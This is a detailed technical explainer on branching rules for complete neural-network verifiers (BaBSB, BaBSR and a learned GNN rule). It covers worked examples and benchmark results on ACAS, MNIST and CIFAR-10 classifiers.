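BaBSB's fast bound comes from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's work on training robust networks, and needs one backward pass through the network instead of a linear program. For each input, BaBSB computes this bound for the two halves that cutting it would produce, and keeps the lower, which is the worse of the two. It then cuts the input for which that number is highest. An ACAS network has five inputs, so each choice takes ten of these bounds.

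The running example, proving y > −5 for inputs between −2 and 2, shows how the two ways of cutting inputs differ. The first cut is a tie for both verifiers because the two edges are equally long and the worse half has a bound of −5.33 whichever input is cut. If both verifiers cut x₁ at 0, only the positive half needs more work.

BaB now cuts x₂, the longer edge, and so builds the nine-node tree described earlier. BaBSB compares the two possible cuts first:

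| Next cut in the positive half | Bounds of the two parts | Worse bound | Nodes in the finished tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ (BaB's choice) | −5 and −5 | −5 | 9 |
| x₁ (BaBSB's choice) | −4.8 and −3.6 | −4.8 | 5 |

In this network, the fast bound equals the linear program's bound because only the upper limits on a and b affect the minimum of y, and both methods use the slanted side of the triangle for those limits. If both verifiers had started with x₂ instead, BaB would have needed 11 nodes and BaBSB 7.

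The tie at the first cut points to a weakness in BaBSB's rule, which ignores the better half of each cut. Cutting x₁ finishes one half immediately, while cutting x₂ finishes neither. Bunel and colleagues mention alternatives, such as using the higher of the two bounds or their product. Using the higher bound would have broken the tie in favour of x₁.

On this example reluBaB builds the same five-node tree as the ReLU splits described earlier, so it does as well as BaBSB. In a deeper network, cutting an input has an advantage because a smaller input region makes it easy to tighten the intermediate bounds in every layer, while fixing a ReLU may do little for the layers before it. Cutting an input also never creates an impossible subproblem, whereas fixing several ReLUs may require a combination of states that no input can produce.

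### Results on ACAS

CollisionDetection was easy. Most solvers finished all 500 properties in about ten seconds each, and Planet, Reluplex and integer programming were especially fast. Only reluBaB was much slower.

On ACAS, Reluplex solved 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved all but three (98.40%) in one hour, and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. Planet, which has to fix the state of all 300 ReLUs before it can report a counterexample, failed on every false property.

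BaBSB was faster overall even though it spent far longer on each subproblem, or node. Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per node on 20 of the ACAS properties. Their integer-programming method, MIPplanet, gives Gurobi the big-M encoding, with intermediate bounds from the triangle relaxation.

| Verifier | What it splits | Linear-programming solver | Time per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | input chosen by the cheap bound | Gurobi | 1.81 s |
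| BaB | longest input edge | Gurobi | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | first ambiguous ReLU | Gurobi | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | ReLU repaired too often | GLPK | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | 0-or-1 variable chosen by Gurobi | Gurobi | 0.017 s |
| Planet | ReLU chosen by its SAT solver | GLPK | 0.0015 s |

Planet can visit about 1,200 nodes in the time BaBSB takes to visit one. At these rates, Planet would visit almost five million nodes in two hours and still leave many properties unsolved, while BaBSB would visit about 2,000 in the hour it needed to solve nearly all of them. BaBSB spends most of its time computing intermediate bounds, which takes as many as 600 linear programs per node on an ACAS network.

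ACAS is now routine for most verifiers. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, still includes it under the name ACAS Xu. In the results of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), eight verifiers each proved one typical property in 0.96 to 28.4 seconds. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), six of seven verifiers each proved another in 2.08 to 42.6 seconds, and no time is listed for the seventh. One verifier took about eight seconds on nearly every true property in the 2025 results, which suggests that much of its time was start-up rather than search. Differences of a few seconds on ACAS are now weak evidence of which verifier searches better. The competition machines also differ from the 2017 machine, so these times don't give an exact speed-up.

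### Rebuilt bounds and smart branching

Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSB's lead to smart branching and to recomputing intermediate bounds at every node. BaBSB differs from BaB only in using smart branching to choose which input to split, and it visited about a tenth as many nodes. On ACAS, splitting inputs (BaB) and splitting ReLUs (reluBaB) worked about equally well.

To assess the effect of rebuilding, they compare reluBaB with Planet. Both methods split ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation, but Planet does not completely rebuild its triangles after each split. In the comparison, reluBaB solved many more properties, but rebuilding is not the only difference between the two methods. Planet also uses a different linear-programming solver, learns clauses from failed combinations, and lets the SAT solver's heuristics choose which ReLU to split.

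A separate measurement better isolates the effect of rebuilding the triangle relaxations. The group drew boxes of decreasing size around the input where a network's output is lowest, and computed a lower bound on the output in each box twice, once with the triangles from the full input region and only the input limits changed, and once with the triangles rebuilt for that box. Rebuilding gave much higher bounds, and the difference was larger on a deep ACAS network than on the CollisionDetection network.

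The running example shows why input cuts depend on rebuilding the triangles. The original triangles allow a + b to be as large as x₁ + 4. If a verifier keeps them, any box that includes x₁ = 2 has a bound of −6, however small the box, and the search never ends. With rebuilt triangles, two cuts of x₁ are enough. A ReLU split helps even without rebuilding, because fixing a ReLU removes its triangle. This may be why Planet could work without rebuilding, though with a larger tree.

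Integer programming also benefits from tighter intermediate bounds. In an appendix to the 2020 version, Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi the same ACAS problems in the same encoding, once with bounds from interval arithmetic and once with bounds from the triangle relaxation. Gurobi was much slower with the interval bounds. Even replacing −l and u in the encoding with the larger of the two, which loosens one constraint slightly, made the solver perform worse.

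Tighter bounds aren't always worth their cost, though. On CollisionDetection, where the network is shallow, reluBaB's expensive rebuilding only slowed it down.

### Fairness of the comparison

The running times depend partly on the software used to solve the linear programs. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free solver, while the new methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster. Bunel and colleagues kept GLPK because they were comparing the published versions of both tools, and they remind readers to take the difference into account. Reluplex and Planet had the advantage of being written in C++, while the new verifiers were written in Python, which usually runs more slowly.

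Gurobi alone cannot explain the ACAS result. MIPplanet also used Gurobi, but solved fewer properties than Reluplex did with GLPK. The new methods also needed far fewer nodes, and a faster linear-programming solver does not by itself reduce the node count. The ranking on ACAS is therefore more trustworthy than the hundredfold speed-up, part of which may come from Gurobi.

The choice of methods was also narrow. One NeurIPS reviewer asked why Bunel and colleagues had not tried more of the existing integer programming branching rules, and suggested building on SCIP, a fast solver written in C that includes many of them. The experiment shows that BaBSB's rule is much better than cutting the longest edge, but not how it compares with these integer programming rules.

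Another reviewer was disturbed by the results for BlackBox, a baseline that passes the network to Gurobi almost unchanged and lets the solver form its own relaxation. The reviewer estimated from the graph that its counterexamples on CollisionDetection were wrong in about 12% of cases, or around 60 of the 500. The reviewer wrote that rounding errors are familiar in this field, but an error rate above 10% was "unheard of".

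The reviewer suspected that the group's formulation was at fault. An integer-programming solver can't express "less than 0", only "at most 0", so it may accept an input for which the output is exactly 0. Because of rounding, the real output at that input may be slightly positive. The reviewer suggested requiring an output of at most −0.001 instead.

The appendix to the 2020 paper supports this suspicion. When Bunel and colleagues used Gurobi only to check whether a counterexample existed, it stopped at the first solution with an output of 0, and some of these solutions were invalid. They blame the large constants in the big-M encoding. A solver treats δ as 0 if it is close enough to 0. With u = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, for example, the constraint x ≤ u·δ lets a ReLU that the solver treats as off output 0.1. When they set Gurobi to minimise the output and stop only at a negative value, both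 BlackBox and MIPplanet solved all 500 properties correctly.

The main text of the same paper still reports several false counterexamples for BlackBox, although it describes the minimising version. The graph there may be left over from the earlier experiment. Either way, the errors came from the encoding, not from integer programming itself, and the scores excluded them because every counterexample had to work on the real network. Reluplex also gave false counterexamples, on TwinStream, a set of artificial networks whose properties are all true by construction.

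### Whether hard properties are hard for every verifier

On PCAMNIST, almost all methods slowed down as the number of inputs or the layer width increased, and as the margin approached zero, whether the property was true or false. Bunel and colleagues took this shared pattern as a sign that hard properties are "intrinsically hard and not just hard for a specific solver". MIPplanet was less consistent, which they thought might be because Gurobi changes its strategy with problem size.

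A much larger experiment at Leiden University tested individual problems. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time. Forty-one of the networks classify MNIST digits and 38 classify colour photographs from CIFAR-10. König tested robustness around 100 pictures for each network, with a one-hour limit per problem, and concentrated on ε = 0.012.

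Five of the verifiers run on ordinary processors: BaBSB, Neurify, Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), VeriNet and nnenum. VeriNet combines symbolic intervals with a search for adversarial examples, and nnenum passes geometric sets of possible values through the network layer by layer. The table gives the five verifiers' results on the 2,500 MNIST problems and 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems with ReLU networks and no max-pooling. A verifier's "marginal contribution" is the number of problems it solved that none of the other four did.

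| Verifier | MNIST solved | MNIST marginal contribution | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

Together, the five verifiers solved 1,913 of the MNIST problems, but only 42 were solved by all five. BaBSB came last on MNIST, yet it proved or refuted 23 properties that no other verifier did. König points out that a user could exploit such differences by running two verifiers in parallel. Neurify and VeriNet, given half an hour each, solve 963 of the CIFAR-10 problems, while Neurify alone solves 915 in an hour.

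Two excellent verifiers that solve the same problems would both have a marginal contribution of zero. König therefore also reports the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the number of new problems a verifier solves when the verifiers are added to the set one at a time, averaged over every possible order. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum have by far the highest Shapley values, although their marginal contributions are the two lowest.

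Some of the variation comes from software errors rather than search. König ran the verifiers with default settings through a common interface, and many could not process certain networks. On CIFAR-10, each of the five verifiers had errors unrelated to time or memory on at least 1,400 problems. Neurify had 1,000 such failures on MNIST, mostly because it requires images in a different format. A property that Neurify cannot load isn't hard for it in the sense that Bunel and colleagues meant, so the raw counts exaggerate how much the algorithms complement one another.

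The effect of ε is harder to explain in this way, because changing ε does not change the network's format. Across nine values from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved far fewer MNIST problems than most of the other verifiers when ε was small, but matched or beat them when ε was large. Its marginal contribution rose steeply as the others' fell. The general trends on PCAMNIST can still be right, since a larger network may slow down every verifier even if different problems are difficult for each one. But those trends don't justify assuming that a property is inherently hard because one verifier failed on it.

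The ranking of the three GPU verifiers depended on the dataset. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST problems (2,247), while BaDNB, the Oxford group's later verifier, solved the most on CIFAR-10 (2,332, against 1,828 for α,β-CROWN). In the 2022 competition, by contrast, König found that the other GPU verifiers solved almost no problems that α,β-CROWN did not. The competition's robustness problems used only 17 networks, and developers could adapt their tools to them in advance, so its results reflect what an expert can get from a verifier. König used default settings, which give results closer to what an ordinary user would get.

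Comparing GPU verifiers with the others raises a new version of the GLPK problem, because the hardware differs as well as the software. König compared them at equal rental cost. A suitable GPU machine from Amazon cost 46.9 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, so König cut the GPU verifiers' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. They still solved the most problems in many categories, but Marabou had the largest marginal contribution on the MNIST ReLU networks over all nine values of ε.

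BaBSB had no marginal contribution at ε = 0.012 once the GPU verifiers were included. It had timed out on 1,757 of the 2,500 MNIST problems. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so BaBSB must compute 1,568 quick bounds before each cut, compared with ten on ACAS, and each cut narrows the range of only one pixel.

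## BaBSR, a rule for choosing which ReLU to split

Bunel and colleagues designed a second rule, BaBSR, for the 2020 journal version of their paper because BaBSB was slow on images. SR stands for "smart ReLU". The rule scores every ambiguous ReLU in a single backward pass through the network and splits the one with the highest score. Branch-and-bound with BaBSR beat a commercial integer-programming solver on most properties of two image classifiers, but did badly on small networks whose neurons duplicate one another.

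### The cost of a good choice

No single pixel has much influence on the label of an MNIST digit, so a verifier that splits inputs may need to split many of them before its bounds improve, and each split adds a subproblem. Bunel and colleagues point out that inputs are also a small share of the places where a verifier could split a large network. Their larger MNIST network has 784 inputs and 4,804 ReLUs.

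The most accurate way to choose among those ReLUs is strong branching, which tries every possible split, computes the bounds of both halves, and keeps the split that improves them most. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call it one of the best rules for keeping the search tree small, but computationally prohibitive. If all 4,804 ReLUs were ambiguous, choosing one split would require solving 9,608 linear programs. Each took at least two seconds on this network, so the choice would take more than five hours.

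BaBSB made strong branching practical for inputs by replacing the linear program with a bound that is faster to compute. This would still be too slow for ReLUs, because each candidate would need two backward passes. BaBSR therefore simplifies the bound further, so that the verifier needs only one pass for all the candidates.

### The Wong–Kolter bound

The training method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) repeatedly computes a bound for every training picture, so solving a linear program each time would be too slow. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle relaxation is a network almost the same as the one that computes gradients during training. Choosing one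 permitted solution in advance gives a bound in a single backward pass.

The pass rewrites the output as a linear function of earlier and earlier layers. For an ambiguous ReLU with input x̂, output x and intermediate bounds l and u, let s = u/(u − l), and let g be the coefficient of x in the linear function so far.

1. If g is negative, a large x lowers the output, so the pass replaces x with the upper side of the triangle, s(x̂ − l).
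2. If g is positive, a small x lowers the output, so the pass replaces x with the line s·x̂, which never lies above the ReLU.
3. It then replaces x̂ with its own formula, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant β, called the bias.
4. At the inputs, it sets each input to whichever of its limits makes the function smallest.

A ReLU that is always on keeps its coefficient, and one that is always off drops out. In step 2, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would also give a valid bound. Wong and Kolter chose the slope s because both replacements then multiply the coefficient by the same number, which makes the whole pass linear. (The 2020 paper misprints the conditions for this step, setting the coefficient to zero when u is positive instead of when it is negative.)

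The running example is y = −a − b, with â = x₁ + x₂, b̂ = x₁ − x₂ and inputs between −2 and 2. Both ReLUs have g = −1, l = −4 and u = 4, so s = ½. The pass gives:

y ≥ −½(â + 4) − ½(b̂ + 4) = −x₁ − 4 ≥ −6

The intermediate bounds come from the same procedure. For each hidden unit, a verifier treats the layers before it as a small network and computes a lower bound on that unit's input, then an upper bound by reversing the signs.

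### The score

An ambiguous ReLU adds two constants to the Wong–Kolter bound. The first, g·s·β, comes from its bias. The second, g·h, appears only when g is negative. Here h = −u·l/(u − l) is the height of the triangle at x̂ = 0, where the relaxation is furthest from the real ReLU. In the example h is 2, so each ReLU lowers the bound by 2.

Fixing the ReLU removes the triangle and the constant g·h with it. If the ReLU is off, the bias term disappears too, and if it is on, the bias term becomes g·β. The bound therefore changes by these amounts:

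- off: T − g·s·β
- on: T + g·(1 − s)·β

Here T is −g·h when g is negative and 0 otherwise. BaBSR's score is the absolute value of the smaller change. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) gives the same quantity with the signs reversed, so its formula has a maximum where the original has a minimum.

Changing a ReLU's coefficient also changes every coefficient between that ReLU and the inputs. The score ignores these changes, so one pass is enough, because g, s, h and β are known for every ReLU when it ends. Bunel and colleagues justify this shortcut by observing from their data sets that the two constants usually account for most of the improvement when the weights within each layer are of similar size.

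The running example has no biases, so both ReLUs score T = 2. By this score, splitting either one should raise the bound from −6 to −4 in both halves. For a, the bound does rise to −4 when the ReLU is off, but it stays at −6 when the ReLU is on. Fixing a as on doubles its coefficient from −½ to −1, which changes the function of the inputs from −x₁ to −1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The minimum of that function falls from −2 to −4, which cancels the gain of 2 from removing the triangle. The same happens with b. All the weights here are 1 or −1, so similar weights do not guarantee that the upstream effect is small.

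However, the estimate only has to rank the ReLUs correctly. Suppose â has a bias of 2, so â = x₁ + x₂ + 2 and its intermediate bounds are −2 and 6. The whole problem now has a bound of −8.

| Split on | Change if off | Change if on | Score | Worse half, by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | −7 |

BaBSR picks b, as strong branching would if it scored each split by its worse half. The predicted bounds are again too high, but their order is correct.

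The absolute value can produce a misleading score when g is positive. T is then zero, and unless β is also zero, one of the two changes is negative. The absolute value turns this predicted decrease into a positive score, even though adding a constraint can never lower the minimum of a linear program. A ReLU with a large bias can therefore rank highly for a reason unrelated to the relaxation.

### Small scores and sparse layers

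Bunel and colleagues added two exceptions after seeing where the scores failed. One concerns convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. They call such a layer sparse because its full weight matrix is mostly zeros. They found that splits in the sparsest layer often did little to improve the bound. If a network has a large convolutional layer with small patches, BaBSR therefore splits ReLUs in that layer only when the scores in all other layers are small.

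This can exclude most of the candidates. In the larger MNIST network, each unit in the first layer takes input from a 4 by 4 patch of pixels, so about 2% of the layer's possible weights are non-zero, compared with about 8% in the second layer. The first layer contains 3,136 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs.

The other exception applies when all scores are too close to zero to give a useful ranking. BaBSR then chooses at random, preferring layers that are not sparse. De Palma and colleagues describe a different fallback, which ranks the ReLUs by T alone. This ignores the biases and measures only how much the triangle loosens the bound.

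After choosing a ReLU, BaBSR sets its upper bound to 0 in one subproblem and its lower bound to 0 in the other. It then updates the other intermediate bounds, taking the better of interval arithmetic and the Wong–Kolter bound. BaBSB and reluBaB use linear programs for this step, which would take far too long on a large convolutional network. BaBSR solves only one linear program per subproblem, for the final lower bound, and runs the original network on the solution to check whether it is a counterexample. BaBSR needs more splits because its intermediate bounds are looser, but each split takes much less time.

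### Tests on MNIST classifiers

The main tests used robustness properties of two convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits. They included the smaller network because linear programs on the larger one are so slow to solve that a verifier makes few splits within the one-hour limit, which makes branching rules hard to compare.

| | Reduced Robust MNIST | Robust MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 |
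| Properties | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| ε | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Time per linear program | 0.17 s | more than 2 s |
| Linear programs possible in an hour | about 21,000 | fewer than 1,800 |

Bunel and colleagues first tested each verifier with a 100-second limit on simple properties, those that MIPplanet, their integer-programming method, could solve in that time. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB solved none of them, and BaBSB solved a few. Only BaBSR and ERAN did about as well as MIPplanet. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, passes approximate sets of values through the network and, in its complete mode, also solves integer programs. Bunel and colleagues then tested BaBSR, ERAN and MIPplanet on the full sets, with MIPplanet using the same intermediate bounds as BaBSR.

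BaBSR did best overall. On the larger network, it was well ahead of MIPplanet at every level of difficulty, and ERAN came second. On the reduced network, it was far ahead of MIPplanet on easy properties, but its lead shrank as the properties got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. The pattern was the same on PCAMNIST, the set of small digit networks from the earlier benchmark.

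Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become less accurate after many splits. They argue that the search never gets that far on the larger network, because it makes less than a tenth as many splits in the hour. This fits the results, but they did not compare the scores with the real improvements at different depths, which would test it directly. Gurobi, the solver behind MIPplanet, may also get better over a long run.

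Comparing BaBSR with the older verifiers reveals little about the score itself. Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's advantage over Planet and Reluplex to its choice of ReLUs and its ability to stop early, but the three also differ in their bounds and linear-programming software. reluBaB failed instead because it solves up to two linear programs per ReLU at every node. On the larger network, BaBSR's lead over MIPplanet was greatest for false properties, so some of that lead came from finding counterexamples quickly.

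The score may also work unusually well on these two networks because Bunel and colleagues trained them with Wong and Kolter's method, which adjusts the weights to improve the Wong–Kolter bound. The score is derived from that bound, so it may be less accurate on a network trained in the ordinary way.

Lu and Kumar compared BaBSR with MIPplanet on a network of similar design for CIFAR-10 photographs, also trained with Wong and Kolter's method. They classed a property as easy if BaBSR took up to 800 seconds on it, medium if it took up to 2,400, and hard if it took longer.

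| Properties | BaBSR, average time | MIPplanet, average time | MIPplanet timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (467) | 545 s | 1,499 s | 16.5% |
| Medium (773) | 1,370 s | 2,241 s | 43.0% |
| Hard (426) | 3,128 s | 2,251 s | 46.2% |

The sorting favours BaBSR in the first two rows and counts against it in the third, so the table is not a reliable comparison of the verifiers' speed. It is more useful for checking whether the same properties are hard for different verifiers. BaBSR took more than twice as long on the hard properties as on the medium ones, while MIPplanet's average time barely changed. Much of the difficulty of the hard properties was therefore specific to BaBSR.

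In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the verifier Marabou on 2,355 problems with two branching rules, keeping everything else the same. One was BaBSR's one-pass rule, by then six years old. The other was Marabou's own best rule, which estimates how far each split would reduce the total violation of the ReLU constraints. BaBSR's rule solved 1,192 problems and Marabou's solved 1,174, and each was ahead on three of the six benchmarks.

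Davis and colleagues also measured how much a verifier gains by looking further ahead. For the first five levels of the tree, their method tries splitting each of ten candidate ReLUs, follows each trial with a second split, and counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. Adding this to BaBSR's rule raised the number of problems solved from 30 to 47 on a benchmark of broad input regions, but only from 1,162 to 1,181 on the other five benchmarks combined. α,β-CROWN now uses BaBSR's scores mainly to shortlist ReLUs, then chooses among them using a more accurate bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this to the scores being quick to compute but coarse.

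### TwinStream

Bunel and colleagues built TwinStream, a set of artificial networks, to study how the choice of bounds affects the choice of splits. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network with random weights. Both copies receive the same input, and the last layer subtracts one result from the other and adds a positive constant m. The output is therefore always m, which makes every property true. A verifier that treats the copies as independent cannot detect that their outputs cancel. The 81 problems cover every combination of three values each for the number of inputs, the depth, the width and m.

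MIPplanet solved the most problems, and the two input-splitting methods, BaB and BaBSB, solved the fewest. Among the methods that split ReLUs, BaBSR and reluBaB did worst. reluBaB spent too much time solving linear programs. BaBSR did poorly because its score assumes that fixing one ReLU leaves everything else constant, but when two ReLUs have nearly the same input, fixing one almost fixes the other.

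A network with one ReLU in each copy shows the difficulty. Let the input x lie between −2 and 2, with â = b̂ = x and an output of a − b + 0.5. The relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the verifier must split. ReLU b scores 1 and a scores 0, although fixing either one fixes both. If the verifier splits on a anyway, the "on" half has x ≥ 0, and a linear program would find that b is on as well. BaBSR's quick bounds for b depend only on the original limits of x, so they stay at −2 and 2, and the lower bound on the output does not improve. BaBSR picks b here and finishes at once, but in a deeper network it has to choose among many duplicated ReLUs using scores that miss most of what a split could achieve.

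A variant called BaBSRL recomputes the intermediate bounds of one layer with linear programs after each split and uses faster methods for the rest. It outperformed BaBSR and reluBaB. Bunel and colleagues expect it to suit large networks with highly correlated layers, where they think MIPplanet would become too slow, but TwinStream contains only small networks. They also warn that networks with random weights may not be representative of trained ones.

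### The time spent on linear programs

With BaBSR, choosing a split took almost no time, and most of the remaining time went into solving the one linear program that each subproblem still needed. Bunel and colleagues named this as the main bottleneck for branch-and-bound on large networks. The solving time rose steeply with network size, though they tested too few networks, only two, to establish their claim that it grew exponentially. The larger MNIST network has about four times as many ReLUs as the reduced one, and its linear programs took at least 12 times as long, or 29 times by a second figure in the same paper, which puts them at more than five seconds each.

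The bottleneck also limited research on branching. Lu and Kumar used moderately sized networks so that each verifier could make enough splits for a fair comparison, and even their larger test networks had to be small enough for the linear-programming solver to handle.

Bunel and colleagues proposed several ways around it. A solver written for neural networks could exploit their layered structure, and a GPU might compute tight intermediate bounds quickly. Most of the linear programs serve only to determine whether a subproblem needs another split, which a learned model might predict instead. The group later wrote its own GPU solvers. According to the installation notes for its later verifier, OVAL found that these solvers outperform Gurobi on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons, and even the reduced MNIST network is larger than that.

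## A graph neural network that learns to branch

Strong branching chooses good splits by computing how each one would change the bounds, while BaBSR is fast because it ignores most of those effects. Lu and Kumar sought a compromise by training a second neural network to imitate strong branching. In tests they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020, it halved BaBSR's average time on the hardest properties. A verifier can safely leave this choice to a learned model because the two halves of any split together cover every case, so a bad choice makes the search longer but cannot produce a false proof.

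### How the network scores a ReLU

In a graph neural network, or GNN, each node has a list of numbers called an embedding, and small learned functions update it using the embeddings of linked nodes. Lu and Kumar represent the network being verified as a graph. Every input, every hidden ReLU and the single output becomes a node, and every weight becomes a link with that weight's value. A ReLU's input x̂ and output x share one node because the relaxation's error at that ReLU depends on both.

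The node features are numbers that the verifier already has after bounding a subproblem with a linear program:

- For an input: its lower and upper limits, and its value in the linear program's solution.
- For a hidden ReLU: its intermediate bounds l and u, its bias, its values in the solution, and the dual values of its constraints, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the minimum.
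- For the output: its lower and upper bounds, its bias and its value in the solution.

The solution shows where the relaxation is inaccurate. In the running example, for instance, it sets each ReLU's output 1 above the true value at the input (2, 0).

The GNN updates the embeddings one layer at a time, from the inputs to the output and back. An ordinary GNN updates all its nodes at once, so information moves only one layer per round. Updating layer by layer lets one forward pass bring each ReLU information from all earlier layers, and one backward pass from all later layers. Bounding methods also run in these directions, interval arithmetic forwards and the Wong–Kolter bound backwards. After a fixed number of passes, another learned function computes a score from each ambiguous ReLU's embedding, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score.

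BaBSR's score leaves out what happens between a ReLU and the inputs, which is why it overestimated the gain from fixing ReLU a as on in the running example. A GNN has access to the input ranges and the weights as well as the triangle, so it can learn to account for such effects, though it isn't guaranteed to.

All nodes of the same type share the same learned functions, so the number of parameters to train does not depend on the size of the network being verified. A GNN trained on a small network can therefore also score the ReLUs of a larger one.

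### The training target

Lu and Kumar measure a split by how much of the gap to zero it closes, averaged over the two halves. Let L be the lower bound of a subproblem in canonical form, which is negative if the subproblem still needs splitting, and let L₁ and L₂ be the bounds after the split. The improvement is:

m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L)

It is 0 if neither bound rises and 1 if the bounds of both halves reach zero or more. Bounds above zero count as zero, because a verifier can drop a subproblem once its bound reaches zero.

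The version of the running example with a bias of 2 in â illustrates the measure. Suppose we want to prove that y > −6.5. The canonical output is then y + 6.5, and the whole problem has a bound of −1.5.

| Split on | Bound if off | Bound if on | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.83 |

Both splits finish the "off" half. Splitting on b also closes two thirds of the gap in the other half, while splitting on a leaves the other half no easier than the original problem. Because m is an average, a split that finishes one half and does nothing for the other gets the same score as one that halves the gap in both, even though the two splits may lead to trees of different sizes.

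The GNN doesn't have to predict m itself, only put the best candidates first. Lu and Kumar divide the range of improvements into equal bands and give each ReLU the number of its band as a label. Two ReLUs in the same band are treated as equally good, so the GNN isn't penalised for ordering them either way. For every pair in different bands, the training loss is:

max(0, 1 − (g_better − g_worse))

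Here g is the GNN's score. If b scores 0.3 and a scores 0.1, the loss for that pair is 0.8. The loss is zero when b's score exceeds a's by at least 1. Training minimises the average loss over all such pairs.

### Making the labels affordable

The labels come from strong branching, which is too slow to use during verification. Lu and Kumar started with 565 random CIFAR-10 images and chose one wrong class for each. They then used BaBSR with an 800-second limit to search for an ε that made the property nontrivial but usually not too hard to finish.

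Running every search with strong branching would still have taken too long. Instead, a fast rule made a random number of splits, up to ten, before strong branching labelled the next subproblem, and this process repeated. This gave examples from different depths of the tree without labelling every node in between.

Lu and Kumar also tested only some of the candidates in each subproblem. A typical subproblem had about 1,300 ambiguous ReLUs, and they tried about 140 of them, made up of those that BaBSR rated highly and a random sample that covered every layer. Labelling one subproblem took about 200 seconds, whereas trying all 1,300 would have taken about half an hour.

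They made 17,958 training examples from 430 of the properties and 5,923 validation examples from the rest. At 200 seconds each, the examples would take about 55 days to compute one after another, although the work is easy to divide between machines. They reduced the computation by labelling examples for only the smallest of their three networks and relying on the GNN to transfer to the other two.

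### Correcting bad choices during the search

After a poor split, the two new subproblems often have almost the same features as the one they came from, so the GNN is likely to make a similar mistake in both, and then in all four of their parts. Lu and Kumar therefore added a fail-safe rule. The verifier computes m after each split and, if the improvement is below a fixed threshold, uses BaBSR to make another choice. BaBSR's split usually changes the subproblem enough for the GNN to choose well again.

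Each such correction also provides new training data. In the online version, the verifier takes a small training step that lowers the score of the ReLU the GNN picked and raises the score of the one BaBSR picked. The penalty is larger when BaBSR's choice was much better. These updates adapt the GNN to the property being verified and need no strong branching.

The results therefore come from the GNN and BaBSR combined. BaBSR also helped choose which ReLUs received labels, so the learned rule depends on BaBSR during both training and use.

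### The CIFAR-10 benchmark

Few existing test problems were suitable for comparing branching rules on convolutional networks, so Lu and Kumar built a set of their own from CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes. It uses three networks, all trained by Wong and Kolter's method:

| Network | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 3,172 | 1,666 |
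| Wide | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 6,244 | 300 |
| Deep | 4 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 6,756 | 250 |

Each property concerns one picture and one wrong label, and it holds if no permitted change to the picture gives the wrong label a higher score than the right one. This is easier to prove than full robustness, which requires this for all nine wrong labels.

With a fixed ε, many of the properties would have been too easy to prove or too easy to refute, depending on the picture. Lu and Kumar instead used BaBSR in a binary search to find a difficult ε for each picture, with a limit of one hour on Base and two hours on the larger networks. They kept only the properties that BaBSR proved or timed out on, so the set is good for testing how well a method proves true properties but poor for testing how well it finds counterexamples.

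The Base properties are the easy, medium and hard ones from the earlier comparison of BaBSR with MIPplanet, sorted by BaBSR's running time.

Researchers widely used the benchmark to test later verifiers. The first annual verification competition, in 2020, included a subset of it, which Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021) describe in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*. The 2021 competition had a related set named oval21, with ten pictures for each of the three networks. It required robustness against every wrong label and allowed 12 minutes per problem, instead of an hour or two. The papers on Oxford's BaDNB and on β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, report times on 100 properties per network.

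This reuse lets researchers compare methods across several years, but the values of ε still mark the limit of what BaBSR could prove with Gurobi in 2019. A verifier with much faster bounds may prove most of these properties easily, and the set contains few problems that would reveal a weakness in a verifier's search for counterexamples.

### Results on the three networks

All the branch-and-bound versions used the same bounds, so any difference between them comes from the choice of splits. These are the results on the hard Base properties, where a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds:

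| Method | Average time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 3,128 s | 41.3% |
| MIPplanet | 2,251 s | 46.2% |
| GNN | 1,577 s | 21.6% |
| GNN with online learning | 1,369 s | 18.3% |

The GNN learned from properties most of which BaBSR could solve within 800 seconds, so its success here shows that it can handle much longer searches than it saw in training. Online learning made a smaller difference, reducing the average time by a further 13%.

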